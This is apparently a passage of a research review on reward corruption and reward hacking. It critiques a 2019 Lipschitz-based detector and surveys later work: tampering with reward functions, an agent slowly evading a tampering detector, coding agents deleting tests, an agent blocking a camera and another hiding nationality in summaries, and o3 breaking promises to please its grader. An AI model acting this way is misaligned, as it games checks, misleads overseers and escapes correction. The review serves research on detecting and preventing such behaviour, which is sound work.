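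Another odd entry in the table is the observed reward of 64 for Algorithm 2 in OnTheWay, which equals the true reward. A corrupt cell there shows a reward of 11 instead of the true 8, so an agent on the best route should observe 67. Most likely, the column records the reward after Algorithm 2 has replaced it. The Corners result cannot confirm this, because the best route there avoids the corrupt cells and gives 64 either way.

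The team's code could confirm the values. The grids belong with *safe_grid_gym*, a companion repository that adapts DeepMind's AI safety gridworlds to a standard programming interface and adds some toy environments. Its README does not list the grids' rewards, so the argument for 8 depends on the arithmetic.

### Why learning was slower

Mancuso and colleagues attribute the slower learning to smaller differences in payoff between good and bad behaviour, but this is hard to reconcile with their method. Once the bounds have settled, the repaired reward equals the true reward, which is 6 in the corrupt corners of Corners and 8 in the corrupt cells of OnTheWay. From then on, the agent faces the same task as the one that saw the true reward all along.

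The early estimates are not a good explanation either. In Corners, an estimate of 5 instead of 6 makes the corner look worse and so *increases* the difference between going there and going to the goal. In OnTheWay, the first estimate for a corrupt cell may be 7 instead of 8, which makes the best route look slightly less attractive, but the estimate becomes exact as soon as the agent visits (1, 1). A more plausible cause is that the rewards change while PPO is learning, so it has to unlearn predictions based on earlier estimates, although the paper does not test this experimentally.

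Chance may account for part of the difference too. Without corruption, the corrected OnTheWay grid has the same start, goal and rewards as Corners, yet PPO needed 31,410 episodes on one and 45,310 on the other, or 44 percent more. The settings may have differed, since the team's *safe grid agents* code can automatically tune the learning rate and the discount on future rewards. Swapping the two baselines would change the slowdown to 1.26 in Corners and 3.00 in OnTheWay. The experiments show that the agent can find the best policy in both grids, but they give only a rough idea of the extra training it needs.

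### Learning the metric

Detection, the bounds and the repaired reward all depend on the distance between states. For tasks with no obvious distance measure, Mancuso and colleagues propose learning one.

If the agent learned the metric from observed rewards, by placing states with very different rewards far apart, it would put the corrupt corner far from its neighbours. The violations would then disappear, and the agent would treat the false reward as genuine.

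The number of steps needed to get between two states is a safer source, because false rewards do not affect it. On an open grid, it gives the Manhattan distance used in the paper. It is less suitable where some moves are one-way, since a metric must be the same in both directions. It also fails where a single step greatly changes the true reward, as with the ball at the goal line.

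## Reward hacking research since 2019 and the place of the spiky assumption

At least three later papers cite the 2019 paper, all from 2020, but none of them uses its algorithm. There is no known published extension of the work, nor any known attempt to learn the distance metric from data, which Mancuso and colleagues had proposed.

Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of sparse rewards of different magnitudes in the speed of learning*, added extra rewards at random while training a simulated robot. They cited the project only incidentally, as an example of recovering a corrupted reward, which they were not trying to do. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a simulator in which physical objects store the agent's feedback, so the agent can disturb that feedback. They listed the spiky method among the designs they hoped others would test there. Uesato,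 Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, objected that methods that try to identify false feedback either need burdensome checks or leave the agent a reason to tamper wherever the detector has a loophole.

Others who worked on the gap between observed and true reward made different assumptions about it.

### Limiting the amount of corruption

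One line of theory limits the amount of corruption without restricting its shape. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that learns over many episodes of H steps each. In C of these episodes, an adversary chooses both the rewards and where each action leads. The agent knows neither C nor which episodes are affected. The paper's examples include click fraud in online advertising and patients in a clinical trial who do not follow their prescriptions.

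An adversary can do great harm by corrupting the first few episodes, when an ordinary algorithm is still exploring and may wrongly give up on a good action. Lykouris and colleagues therefore run several learners side by side, each able to tolerate more corruption than the last. The less tolerant ones find good actions quickly, and the more tolerant ones correct their mistakes. With S states, A actions and T steps in total, the regret is at most

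(C + 1) · Õ(√(SAT) + AS(C + S)) · poly(H),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and poly(H) is some polynomial in the episode length. If C stays fixed, regret grows only with the square root of T, so the average regret per step shrinks to zero. The price of corruption is still high, because C multiplies the whole expression. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000, and 100 corrupt episodes raise that term to 101,000. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the multiplication with an added term, though Lykouris and colleagues point out that the newer algorithm is computationally inefficient.

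These bounds don't help with the faults that the camp project studied. In the Corners grid, the two corrupt corners show the same false reward in every episode, so every episode is corrupt and C equals the number of episodes. The bound then exceeds the regret of the worst possible policy. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* similarly assumes that an adversary corrupts a fixed fraction of the data points.

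In this literature, *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* is closest to the 2019 idea. It studies a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and there are no states to move between. It assumes both that similar actions have similar true rewards and that an adversary can change the observed rewards by a total of at most C. Here too, the protection depends on the limit on total corruption, and the false rewards need not stand out from the rewards of similar actions.

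### Tampering that lasts

In a corrupt reward MDP, corruption is a fixed property of each state. In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues study agents that can change the reward function itself. In their example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want to maximize the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. One tile holds the reward for a rock and another holds the reward for a diamond, and the agent switches a tile's value between −1 and +1 by standing on it. The values start out wrong, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, but visiting the user corrects them.

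An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike. With one of each in the goal area, the observed reward is 2 and the true reward is 0.

A spike detector would find nothing wrong. The agent can set the values while the goal area is empty and they have no effect on the reward. It can then push in one object at a time, and the observed reward rises by 1 with each. If every move counts as a distance of 1, no two states on this path violate the Lipschitz condition, and Algorithm 1 returns an empty list.

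Cruder tampering does cause a jump in reward, but the detector may then flag the wrong states as corrupt. Suppose an agent takes control of its reward channel after three steps of a ten-step episode and observes a reward of 100 from then on. As in the corridor where most cells were corrupt, the algorithm discards the three uncorrupted states and keeps the rest. Longer tampering produces more matching false rewards, which make one another look normal.

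Everitt and colleagues note that nobody can identify this kind of tampering from a standard MDP alone, because it depends on which part of the world the designers regard as the reward function and how they meant the agent to behave around it. Their remedy changes the agent's objective rather than detecting tampering. The agent predicts the outcomes of its actions and scores them with its current reward function, so it gains nothing from having a more generous function later.

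An agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later behaviour will protect its current one, so on the grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if it would keep its current goals does not avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended. This second approach works only if the designers can separate the reward function from the rest of the world and the function does not itself affect what happens there.

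### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues keep decoupled feedback but apply it to actions instead of states. A supervisor scores each action by how good it is in the long run, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. In every state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

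They assume that tampering shifts all feedback in a given state by the same amount, whichever action the agent asks about. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between working, which has a true approval of 1, and tampering, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 100 to whatever feedback arrives next. An ordinary agent, which asks about the action it has just taken, receives 100 for tampering and 1 for working. If the agent instead draws the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, the extra 100 arrives half the time for either question, so the feedback averages 51 for working and 50 for tampering, which preserves the true difference of 1.

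The proof generalises this example. If k is the action the agent asks about and c is the shift in the feedback, the expected effect of c on a policy-gradient update is E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)], and the second factor is always zero. A lasting shift cancels for the same reason, so the method can work under tampering that would make a spike detector fail.

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in *REALab*, where an agent collects apples in a 3D room. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards.

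| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The second row is directly relevant to the 2019 method. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, penalised the agent for suspected tampering, and ended the episode when the network's estimated probability of tampering passed 50 percent. The network detected every case of tampering by a separate agent that had learned to tamper without a detector. But an agent trained against the network eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the cut-off in 46 percent of episodes.

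A Lipschitz test has no learned weights for an agent to exploit, and it detects every corrupt reward in an environment that meets the spiky assumption. But Algorithm 2 also trains the agent on any reward the detector doesn't flag. If an environment contains one false reward that rises sharply and another that rises gradually, the method removes the first and trains the agent to pursue the second.

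Decoupled approval can also fail if an action raises the feedback only for questions about that same action. For example, a sales pitch might persuade the supervisor that sales pitches are good.

### Do exploits in code look like outliers?

Much recent work on reward hacking concerns language models that write code, often with a reward for passing tests. A state would have to include the conversation so far, the files and the test results. A distance that makes the true reward smooth over such states is hard to find, because changing a single character can turn a failing program into an honest solution. If each changed character adds a distance of 1 and rewards run from 0 to 1, no violation is possible. If each adds only 0.01, a correct program surrounded by failing near-copies looks like a spike, and the detector discards it, as it discarded the lone goal in the 5 × 5 grid.

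*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly calls anomaly detection based on simple states or visit counts "inherently insufficient" for language models. It argues that detectors must examine meaning and the models' internal activity.

Researchers had already moved away from single states by 2022, when one group framed detection as comparing whole policies. A detector was given a trusted policy of moderate ability and had to decide whether another policy was behaving abnormally. This approach works without smooth rewards but requires a trusted policy.

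*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) comes closest to a learned metric. Its reward model learns from human preferences and compresses each response into a short list of numbers meant to keep only what matters for those preferences. In this compressed space, responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking lay far from the normal ones, as measured by Mahalanobis distance, which scales the distance from the centre of a cloud of points by how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. Some exploits therefore do look like outliers, given the right representation. Unlike the distance in the 2019 paper, however, this one measures how unusual a response is and does not limit how far the rewards of two responses may differ, so it cannot be used to replace a false reward.

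Exploits can also become the norm. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that can pass either by fixing their code or by deleting the test that exposes the bug. When they trained agents without a strong penalty for cheating, 82–91 percent of the passing solutions were cheats, so a method that looked for rare cases would have picked out the honest solutions instead.

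Their detector relies on labelled examples instead. They collected 173,561 coding attempts by the model Qwen3-8B and labelled every attempted shortcut, including those that failed. The detector combines features of the finished files with internal states that the model already produces as it writes. On average, it had a 0.997 probability of ranking a cheating solution above an honest one for the same problem, and it added only 8 milliseconds. When used as a strong penalty in training, it cut the share of passing solutions that cheated to 1–5 percent. It also stayed accurate as the model changed, which the 2020 tampering detector had failed to do. The improvement is encouraging, though the labelled attempts all come from one fairly small model, and a more capable one might find shortcuts unlike any in the examples.

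Another option is to have a language model judge the work. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models as judges, without special training, on 5,021 responses from eleven datasets. The best scored 0.962 on a similar ranking measure and was right more than 93 percent of the time. Such a judge needs information about the task's purpose, which no distance between states can provide. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), models were much worse at detecting exploits that depend on the meaning of the task than those visible in the form of the code. They did better when they saw more legitimate attempts alongside the suspicious ones, much as the spiky method needs enough uncorrupted states near each corrupt one.

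### Changing what the agent optimises

David Lindner of the camp team also worked on *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which presents an approach that needs no detector. *MONA* distinguishes one-step exploits from multi-step ones, where an early step sets up a later payoff. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the incentive for multi-step exploits.

An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future reward. MONA replaces expected future reward with a supervisor's approval, which reflects how useful the supervisor expects the action to be later. The agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a later exploit, but it can still carry out long plans if the supervisor approves of each step.

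One test of MONA uses a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode should end after one box, but it ends only if the camera sees the box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent, whose approval was based on a policy that did the task properly, pushed in one box as intended. The false reward for the second box looks the same as the legitimate reward for the first, so a spike detector would have no basis for flagging only the second.

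The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In a separate test with loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a frozen model later made, and the agent learned to influence those decisions by hiding the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries.

The 2019 grids show how MONA differs from repairing the reward. In Corners, suppose an agent maximises only its next reward, with approval breaking ties in favour of the goal. After one step along the edge, it sees a 7 towards the centre and a 6 further along. It turns inwards, follows the diagonal and earns the full 64 without coming next to a corrupt corner. In OnTheWay, an agent at (1, 1) sees 11 in the corrupt cells behind it and 9 in the cells ahead. It would turn back unless approval favoured going ahead by more than 2 points. This is a one-step exploit, which MONA is not claimed to prevent.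 Algorithm 2 deals with it by changing the 11 to an 8.

MONA also prevents the agent from learning good plans whose value the supervisor cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably do not need MONA and advise trying better monitoring first.

### When no training reward is false

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines a problem that can arise even if every reward in training is correct, which in the 2019 paper's terms means that no state is corrupt. A model may learn to do whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves just like one that shares their aims.

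To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. They then gave each model a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

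The late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. Later versions also sided more with the grader, on average, on neutral matters of coding style, though the strength of this trend varied between tests.

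False rewards can make this tendency stronger. The team also measured a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to exploit tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Catching false rewards during training may therefore prevent particular exploits and also limit what a model learns about pleasing its grader.
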